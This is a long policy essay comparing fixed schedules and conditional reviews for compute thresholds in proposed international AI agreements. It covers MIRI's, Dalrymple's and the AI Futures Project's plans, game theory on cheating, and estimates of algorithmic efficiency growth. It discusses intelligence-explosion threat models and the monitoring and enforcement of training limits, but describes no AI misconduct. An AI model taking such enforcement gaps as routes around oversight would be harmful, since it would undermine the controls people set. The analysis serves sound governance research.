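# Fixed schedules and conditional review for compute thresholds in AI agreements

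## What compute thresholds are and how an agreement can stage them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to the training of an artificial intelligence system. Developers train the largest AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the number of arithmetic operations those chips perform is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Governments have used compute thresholds to identify models that need extra scrutiny. Some researchers want to go further and have drafted international agreements under which states would ban training above a certain threshold.

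An agreement based on a compute threshold needs an initial number and a way to change it later. Negotiators can write the later levels and their dates into the original text, or make each change depend on a test, a review or a vote. They must also decide which way the limit moves. It might rise as confidence in safety grows, or fall as developers learn to do more with less compute.

### What the limits count

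Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one basic arithmetic step on numbers in the notation computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip performs them. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs just under 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

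The definitions matter because developers will look for gaps in them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the fullest set. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human ability. It counts operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, then uses the higher figure, so switching to a less precise number format does not lower the count.

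Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from large datasets, and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any training run after pre-training. They also count all further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training. Without that clause, a company could keep improving its best existing model under the looser limit for new models. Ordinary use of a finished model does not change its parameters, so it does not count towards any of these totals.

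States would prohibit training above a strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP and post-training above a separate strict threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Above the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to report the run before it began and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

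A capability threshold applies to what a system can do, regardless of how much computing went into it. An example would be a rule against any model that can carry out advanced AI research unaided. Scher and colleagues include a limited version of this idea in their compute rules, since their technical body could pause a monitored run if the model showed worrying abilities.

### Why proposals limit compute

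MIRI's team would rather limit capability directly. But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, and by then a dangerous model already exists. A developer can, however, estimate training compute before the run starts, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure independently. A developer is also unlikely to exceed a compute threshold by accident. Pistillo and colleagues add that only very expensive runs reach a high threshold, so the rule doesn't affect small companies and university researchers.

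Compute is an imprecise measure of a model's capability, because better data and better algorithms can make a smaller run yield a more capable model than a larger one. Researchers understand the effect of compute fairly well for pre-training, but much less well for post-training or for the compute a model uses to answer questions. They also have not settled every question about how to count FLOP.

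MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows where to set the thresholds. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but someone would still have to connect that error to real-world abilities. The laws also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are currently changing. MIRI therefore describes its strict threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, used with the methods available before the agreement, is too little to produce superintelligence. The monitored threshold is a second gamble that 10^22 FLOP would remain too little even with any secret research done after the agreement.

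MIRI defends the low thresholds with the analogy of a driver in fog, who should brake because he knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. The analogy is fair, but it is most persuasive to people who already think the cliff may be close. MIRI concedes that too low a threshold would forgo a great deal of value. People who think the next tenfold increase in compute is very unlikely to cause catastrophe will give that loss more weight, and no measurement available today would settle the disagreement.

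Pistillo and colleagues give thresholds a smaller role, as a filter that selects models for closer examination and that regulators must update. An error in a filter leads to a needless evaluation or a missed one. With a strict threshold, no evaluation follows to catch the mistake, so an error either forbids harmless work or permits a run that the agreement was meant to stop. The rules for changing a strict threshold are therefore much more important than the rules for changing a filter.

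### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals on the control of AI hardware. Four focus on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four give figures: the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. Its last column covers a computing facility's speed, which determines how quickly anyone could complete a forbidden run.

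| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on post-training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Limits on facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | No figure; a licence for changes that raise capability | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 FLOP/s |
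| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 FLOP/s |

The proposals' strict thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would ban a new run of that size, while under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's proposal it would be too small to need a licence. MIRI deliberately set its strict threshold below the compute used to train models that already exist, and estimates that a run at that threshold costs around a million dollars.

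With starting points so far apart, staging could make an agreement easier to reach, because parties that cannot agree on one permanent number might still agree on a first number and a way to change it.

### Two kinds of staging and two directions

Suppose an agreement begins with a strict threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under pre-scheduled staging, the text might raise it automatically to 10^26 on a named date three years later. Under adaptive staging, the text would name a condition, or gate, for that increase, such as a finding by an agreed body that developers can reliably control models of the present size. An adaptive agreement also needs a default rule for when the test is inconclusive or the vote fails. If the threshold stays the same by default, anyone who can block a finding can block the increase. If it rises by default, the gate is more like a schedule that can be halted in an emergency.

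A rising cap suits people who regard the limit as temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for eventually lifting their restrictions, including a years-long record of solved problems in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and strong controls on misuse. These conditions are gates, but they are only outlined and have no intermediate thresholds. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route into their agreement, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds stricter duties as political will grows, without necessarily changing any compute threshold.

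Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as efficiency grows, dangerous capabilities need less compute, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering them. Even a falling cap lets the best lawful model improve each year if the cap falls more slowly than efficiency grows.

The danger of a rising cap is that training runs between the old limit and the new one become lawful before anyone has shown that the resulting systems would be safe. Parties could lower the cap again the following year, but any model trained in the meantime would still exist. Scher and colleagues note that once a dangerous model exists, states have to control its use as well as its training.

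An agreement that lowers its compute cap in stages can reach a step that the parties can't verify. Such a step bans training runs between the old limit and the new one, but those runs fit in facilities too small for the other parties to expect to find. The agreement becomes formally stricter, but the parties that comply give up runs that a cheat can continue in secret. Suspicion may do damage even if nobody cheats.

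Both falling and rising caps can be unwise or unverifiable. A falling cap can be unwise in two ways. If it starts at 10^27 FLOP and reaches 10^25 after four years, it permits very large runs in the first year, and developers may hurry to complete them before the limit tightens. If it falls too far, it forbids useful work that posed little danger. A rising cap can be unverifiable because allowing large training runs also means allowing large facilities, and inspectors then have to determine whether a run in a legal facility exceeded the new limit. Scher and colleagues would at first rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, because the on-chip devices that might replace inspectors are still in development.

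A review does not protect against problems it does not test for. For example, parties could require a demanding safety review before every increase in the compute ceiling and still be unable to confirm that anyone respects the new ceiling.

Neither MIRI's discussion of thresholds nor Koopmanschap and Barten's survey compares pre-scheduled with adaptive staging. MIRI explains how to choose initial figures and says that parties can update them. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether enforcement works at several levels, but they assess each level separately and do not examine how an agreement would move from one to the next. The case for either kind of staging therefore has to draw on work written for other purposes.

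### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding international agreement that caps training compute. Existing legal thresholds come from single jurisdictions or the European Union, and they identify which models are subject to further requirements. Pistillo and colleagues trace the first to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses a compute threshold. It comes closest to an international rule because it binds every member state, but exceeding its threshold triggers further duties rather than a ban.

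Pressure for something broader has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories want the ability to slow down if necessary, arguing that no company or country will do so alone, but they do not call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, some added comments that differed about the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form they should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, though he preferred having a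 plan to panicking. The letter is good evidence that people in the companies want some instrument of this kind, but it does not show that they would accept a particular threshold.

The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. Later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with a first follow-up meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

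On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined the agenda: pre-release evaluation of advanced models, human control, and the incident channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It is unclear whether that round took place or what came of it.

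Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the meeting came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

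Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. A strict compute threshold with foreign inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that opposition. Model evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects Bessent listed, would be easier to reconcile with it, and an adaptive agreement would need both before it could test anything. The two presidents are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

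## Fixed schedules and the case for binding parties in advance

The clearest published schedule for moving compute thresholds is *Compute Thresholds*, a short list of rules by David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad. It had appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many writers on AI risk, by 23 July 2023. The rules are meant to prevent what Dalrymple calls a "lab leak", an accident with a dangerous model while it is still in training. They apply to the training run itself because rules about releasing models would come too late.

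### A limit that rises every day

Dalrymple proposes a monitored threshold, called "Frontier", and a strict threshold, called "Horizon". Above the Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors would watch each training run as it happened. They would use a fixed share of the run's compute to test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, and could pause the run if they saw evidence of danger, though the developer could appeal. Above the Horizon threshold, training would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety case convincing and every party's representative agreed.

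Both thresholds would rise slightly every calendar day. Dalrymple gives no starting values or rate. If, for example, a strict threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in three years, it would grow by about 0.21 per cent a day, or less than 7 per cent a month.

Dalrymple wants the cap to rise daily to avoid a shock at the end of a pause. If the cap instead stayed at 10^25 FLOP for three years and then jumped to 10^26 overnight, companies could spend those years buying chips, collecting data and improving training methods, since a cap on training runs forbids none of this. When the pause ended, they could use everything they had saved up in a single run, and the resulting model might be far more capable than any that safety researchers had studied. With a limit that rises daily, developers use their new resources a little at a time and researchers see the intermediate models.

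This works better for chips than for algorithms. A daily limit on FLOP doesn't stop a company from saving up new methods and using them all in one run, and it doesn't control how often a company trains. In the example, a company that trained one model a year, each at the limit, would still more than double its compute each time.

The argument also favors small steps, which a board could approve one by one instead of following a calendar. But no board could hold a serious review every day, so steps as small as Dalrymple's have to be automatic. Negotiators who want a review before each increase must accept larger steps, and therefore some of the jump he is trying to avoid.

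Dalrymple would also let a neutral international board of experts vote to lower both thresholds, through a very rapid formal process, if a discovery allowed developers to do more with the same compute. Without such a vote, the scheduled increases would continue, even if the board's members disagreed or a company kept its discovery secret. That default suits people who find ordinary progress tolerable and worry mainly about surprises, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants evidence of safety before each increase.

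Regulators who use a threshold only as a filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends, have little reason to fix the numbers years ahead. The case for fixing them in advance is strongest when rivals have promised each other to observe the threshold.

### Which steps in Plan A have dates

Plan A proposes such a promise. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that earlier wrote *AI 2027*. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A at its most basic as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI development. Neither would have to worry that the other was cutting corners to get ahead.

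In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed soon after.

These dates, however, come from a scenario rather than a treaty. The AI Futures Project recommends the policies and predicts what would follow from them, but does not expect governments to adopt them. It chose a timeline because a concrete scenario needs one. A diplomat could not use 2040 as the final step of a schedule, because in the scenario it is the year the policy reaches its result.

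The scenario's growth figures for computing power come closest to a dated sequence. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, quotes them from a supplement to the scenario. The world's stock of AI compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (about 25% to 100%) a year from 2034 to 2040. These figures describe all the chips in existence, not the size of a single training run.

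Several other steps wait on conditions:

- According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the plan, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs. Training resumes only after long negotiations have produced a joint regime under which companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models.
- Limits on consumer chips would come only if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.
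- If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing capacity built since it began.

A further pause is harder to classify because it is associated with both a date and a capability level. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, place it in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. Scenario writers can make the two coincide, but treaty drafters would have to choose which one triggered the pause. If AI reached that level in 2032, a rule tied to 2035 would start the pause three years late.

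Plan A is therefore a mixture, and its dates are mostly forecasts. It only weakly supports fixing every step in advance.

### Testing the arguments for fixed dates

One reason to fix the steps in advance is that parties negotiate only once. If every increase or cut needs a new agreement, any party can delay it to win concessions on something else. The advantage could be especially large for the United States, where a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, because one vote could approve ten years of steps.

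But one vote doesn't guarantee ten years of compliance. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, points out that Congress controls legislation and appropriations, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and private companies own the laboratories and data centres. A president who signs a schedule can't settle all of these matters for his successors. The schedule removes the need to agree on the next threshold, but a government must still fund the inspectors and enforce the rules every year.

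Negotiating only once also makes that negotiation harder, because each side has to accept its position many years ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A rising cap that applies equally to everyone might avoid this, since a country that is behind can catch up to the limit while the leader waits. But Forethought considers China nearly catching up with the United States a drawback of Plan A, because China would then be better placed to win a race if the deal failed. The prospect of China catching up might therefore persuade China to sign a schedule and lead the United States to refuse it.

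Fixed dates should also leave less room for lobbying, because a company that wants a higher limit has no meeting to influence if the limit will rise anyway on a known date. This seems right, but companies could lobby over other decisions instead. Under Dalrymple's rules, they would have strong reason to lobby against a vote to lower the thresholds, and they would only need to stop the board from acting. They could also seek exemptions above the Horizon threshold, though the unanimity rule makes those hard to get.

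With a falling cap, companies would have to persuade their governments to suspend the schedule or leave the agreement. That would be more public than influencing a technical review, and probably harder, but it is possible. Forethought cites Nvidia, which it says successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The US government has since tightened its restrictions again, so written rules on AI hardware can change quickly in either direction.

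Investors have a more practical reason to like a schedule. A company that wants to complete its largest lawful run in three months needs about 1,300 H100s at their rated speed if the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and about 13,000 if it is 10^26. Real runs need more because chips rarely work at full speed. If the company knows when the higher limit takes effect, it can order chips and electricity to match. If the increase depends on a review, it may build too early and leave the chips idle, or build too late and fall behind.

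The schedule gives that certainty only if nobody can interrupt it. Dalrymple's board could cut the limit just as a new data centre opened, and it would be most likely to do so when a discovery had made large runs more dangerous. A predictable schedule also means that companies will have their chips in place before the limit rises, and companies that have paid for 13,000 chips because they were promised an increase will fight any attempt to postpone it.

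The last advantage of a fixed schedule is that breaches are easy to identify. Everyone knows the limit for a given day, so a run above it is a violation, and no one has to argue about whether a model passed an ambiguous safety test. A government that wants to impose penalties needs a clear case of this kind.

Even when the limit is clear, the size of a training run may be hard to determine. Dalrymple would count all the computing that led to a model since before September 2021. If a company fine-tuned one model to make another, the training of both would count, as would the training of any model that generated some of the data. He would also weight each operation by its number format, from 0.7 for a very coarse format to 1.33 for a very precise one, though he says these weights are negotiable. Two competent inspectors could easily disagree by 20 per cent, which equals almost three months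 of scheduled increases at the rate in the example.

Long runs raise a similar problem. A three-month run might be too large on the day it begins and lawful on the day it ends, and Dalrymple doesn't specify which day's limit applies. Drafters could settle this in a sentence. Checking the size of a run is a much bigger task, and he leaves it for future work, "especially below-but-near the Frontier threshold". The limit would therefore start changing before anyone had settled how to measure compliance.

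### Why punishment weakens near the end

A date in a treaty binds a government only if the government would be worse off breaking the promise than keeping it. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon use game theory to examine when that is likely among rivals trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. In their model, no state can directly observe whether another is complying.

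The model has two stages. In the first, each state decides how much to oversee its own AI industry beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. In the second, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

The stages affect each other, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. If one state doubts that the other will become transparent, both may race even though both would prefer restraint. RAND therefore recommends that governments set up compute registries, licensing, facility audits and incident reporting at home, and treat them as part of their security. It also suggests helping a rival pay for oversight, since restraint depends on whichever side finds transparency more costly.

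Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because a state that expects to suffer from an accident it causes has a reason to hold back even if nobody is watching. A state that thinks it can reach AGI first and safely has less reason to hold back, and only the risk of detection and punishment will stop it.

Punishment takes time to hurt, however, and as states come to believe that AGI is near, they expect less time for it. A simple calculation shows the effect, although it is much cruder than RAND's model. Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection, C the monthly cost of the punishment and T the number of months until AGI arrives. Cheating pays when

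G > p × C × T.

If the gain from cheating would offset six months of punishment and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, the threat of punishment deters a rational state only while more than twelve months remain.

RAND proposes creating penalties early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up, and designing them to still matter after AGI exists. For example, a state might lose a promised share of the benefits if inspectors later found that it had cheated. But the winner of a race to AGI might be powerful enough to ignore the penalty.

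*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game that the United States and China play only once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage because neither side can reward or punish the other later.

The implication for a schedule is an inference, not one of RAND's reported findings. Suppose a rising cap has a known last step, after which developers may train systems that everyone expects to reach AGI. Both sides then know when it will be too late to punish cheating. Each may expect the other to cheat shortly before that date and plan to cheat a little earlier. In the standard theory of repeated games, this reasoning can extend back one period at a time until cooperation fails at the start. Real governments seldom reason so far ahead, but the months before the last step would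 be tense.

But a state also has less to gain from cheating as the last step approaches, because the run will soon be legal anyway. A state that cheats a month early gets a month's head start. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the time left, it falls as fast as the punishment does, and the approaching date doesn't affect the decision to cheat. The danger remains if even a short lead would be decisive. That depends on how much a state could do with a lead of a few weeks, and so partly on how many chips it has.

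Negotiators could leave out the last step, as Dalrymple does. His thresholds rise indefinitely, so the text sets no end date for restraint, but states will still form their own views about when AGI is close. With a falling cap, the last step is the tightest limit and can stay in force permanently. The parties then face a known end only if the agreement itself expires.

All of this comes from models, which can't be checked against experience because no rivals have yet approached AGI under an agreement. The mechanism is familiar and needs few assumptions, but the size of the gain and the chance of detection are unknown.

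### If the deal collapses

A rising cap makes it worthwhile to build larger data centres, and those data centres will remain if the agreement fails. In the earlier example, a company that prepares for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP has about ten times as many chips as it needed under the old limit. Without an agreement, it could use them for a full year and complete a run four times larger than the highest cap the parties had accepted.

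Forethought's critique of Plan A develops this objection in detail. The plan aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. It slows the improvement of AI software from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips keep growing. Forethought compares the new chips to dry wood that a city piles up while it holds back a fire outside its gates. The chips are useful, but they would make an intelligence explosion much faster if one began.

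Forethought estimates that the stock of compute would be about 100 times larger in 2033 than in 2030, and about 100 times larger again by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would make it about 25 times faster, and four would make it roughly 600 times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

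The later figure is hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that some steps in research take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to run, extra chips will not produce the result on the first day. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to avoid nearly every such delay at once. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, and even an explosion that took two months would leave governments little time to respond.

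Banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could immediately start using all the banned ones. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion, so more potential cheats would need to be watched.

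How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, speeding it up adds little danger. But if chips would have been too scarce for an explosion, and the risk of extinction was about 10 per cent, the agreement could cause the event it was meant to prevent.

The AI Futures Project knew of this objection, and its plan includes an answer it calls mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement in reverse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the aim as making progress reversible, so that if the deal ended, the computing power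 built under it would be lost too.

In theory this solves the problem, but it requires the parties to act very fast and at enormous cost. Inspectors might need to detect a violation within days, while the cheating party tried to deceive them. The other side would then have to destroy the cheating party's data centres before it could defend them or copy its models elsewhere. With three or more powers, the location of the data centres also becomes a problem. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

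Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would actually destroy its rival's data centres, since it could expect to lose its own in return. The expectation of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work by discouraging attacks, but here it discourages enforcement. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, it has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but would have only a tenth as much if both were reduced to the chips they owned before the deal and kept in storage. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

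Forethought suggests a possible fix in which highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This extreme form of advance commitment would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy with no one able to stop it.

The AI Futures Project also replies that cheating probably wouldn't work. It estimates that a covert project has less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, so a government would gain nothing by trying. One reader answered that China might join the deal and run a secret project anyway, because it would benefit from slowing the United States even if the project failed. The estimate also covers only secret cheating. If a government left openly, the parties would depend on the threat of destruction.

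Staged increases can be made less dangerous without being abandoned. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant described a variant, "Plan A*", that restricts the supply of chips and so slows algorithmic progress. He thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Forethought also leans towards holding back hardware first. It accepts that larger models may be easier to make safe, since developers can rely on models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Better algorithms are also more likely than chips to leak to secret projects.

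Forethought's main reason is that starting with few chips is easier to undo than starting by building many. Parties that start with few can add more if they need them, though building will take time. If they build first, they may learn in 2033 that they can't detect violations fast enough, and they would then have to destroy expensive data centres. A pre-scheduled rising cap encourages that construction from the day the parties sign, years before anyone knows whether the means of reversing it will work.

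## How technical progress changes what a fixed threshold permits

A schedule can limit how many operations a training run may use in 2029, but what those operations produce will depend on the training methods and data available then. Negotiators who set the limit are therefore also forecasting how much methods and data will improve.

### Efficiency-adjusted compute

Efficiency-adjusted compute puts training runs from different years on one scale. Let g be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year. If g is 3, a developer needs only a third as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same capability. A cap of T(t) in year t then permits models that would have taken

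T(t) × g^t

FLOP with the methods of the base year. To hold the best lawful model at its base-year level, the cap must fall as

T(t) = T(0) / g^t.

The table applies both formulas to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. All figures are for the end of the third year, and the last two columns are multiples of the base-year compute that the cap permitted at the start.

| Yearly gain g | Cap that holds capability constant | Permitted by a cap that stays at 10^24 | Permitted by a cap that doubles every year |
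|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 27 times | 216 times |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 216 times | 1,728 times |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 4,096 times | 32,768 times |

Technical progress loosens a fixed cap every year, and it may loosen a falling one too. In the earlier example, the cap falls a hundredfold in four years, from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. If g is 3, the cut slightly outpaces progress, and the final cap permits about 80 per cent as much base-year compute as the first. If g is 6, the final cap permits 13 times as much as the first.

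Better chips make a training run at the cap cheaper, but they don't change how many operations the cap allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, reduces the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

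### How fast efficiency grows

Most discussions start from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's team found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7 (usually rounded to 3), with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

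Other figures close to 3 are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists two. One is a guess of about 4 by an executive, Dario Amodei. The other is an estimate of about 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling price of using AI models, so it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

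Data from newer models suggest faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into a single capability scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The parameter k is the amount by which capability rises as compute grows, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

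g = exp(Δb / k).

Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a g of about 6.

To find k, the researchers needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had three, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Llama 2 gives a g of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. With the uncertainty within each family included, g ranges from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

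The same study converts these multiples into gains on a capability scale. If training compute stayed constant, better methods and data would still add about 0.3 units a year. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the central estimate, models would therefore keep improving at more than half the recent pace if training compute were frozen.

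MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that set new records for the least training compute. For 2023 to 2025, the median line gives a g of 16, and a weighted average gives about 60. In one example, a model from the Chinese Qwen series outperformed another Qwen model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the compute.

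Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong questioned its method. One suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result, but without them the median stayed at 16× per year and the average fell only to 44×. He objected more convincingly that the rates for individual capability levels range from about 2× to nearly 30,000× per year, and that newer models may score well because developers trained them for the tests. Even so, he thought 3× was too low for catch-up progress. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2× and 200×.

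The most recent broad review of these estimates is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026. His best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warns that his guess might change from day to day. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes nothing later devoted to the yearly rate. Among other surveys from 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60.

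Better measurement would narrow these ranges, but some of the gap would remain because some estimates measure how fast developers catch up to existing models and others measure how fast the frontier advances. Catching up is easier, since a developer can copy known methods or use the leading model's output as training data. For a compute cap, the relevant rate depends on which models already exist. MIRI's strict threshold is below the compute used for many existing models, so developers working under it could improve at the catch-up rate until they matched those models. After that, they would have nothing better to copy, and the frontier rate would be a better guide to their progress.

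A single value of g may not hold for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which most current language models use. Epoch AI reports that this change cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the savings keep growing with run size, the formula overstates progress for small runs, and a low cap would slow efficiency gains by keeping runs small.

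That would help an agreement, but drafters shouldn't rely on it yet. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

An average rate of progress also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at a g of 3. A schedule with the correct long-run average would still have been badly wrong in the year after such a discovery.

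### What a count of training operations misses

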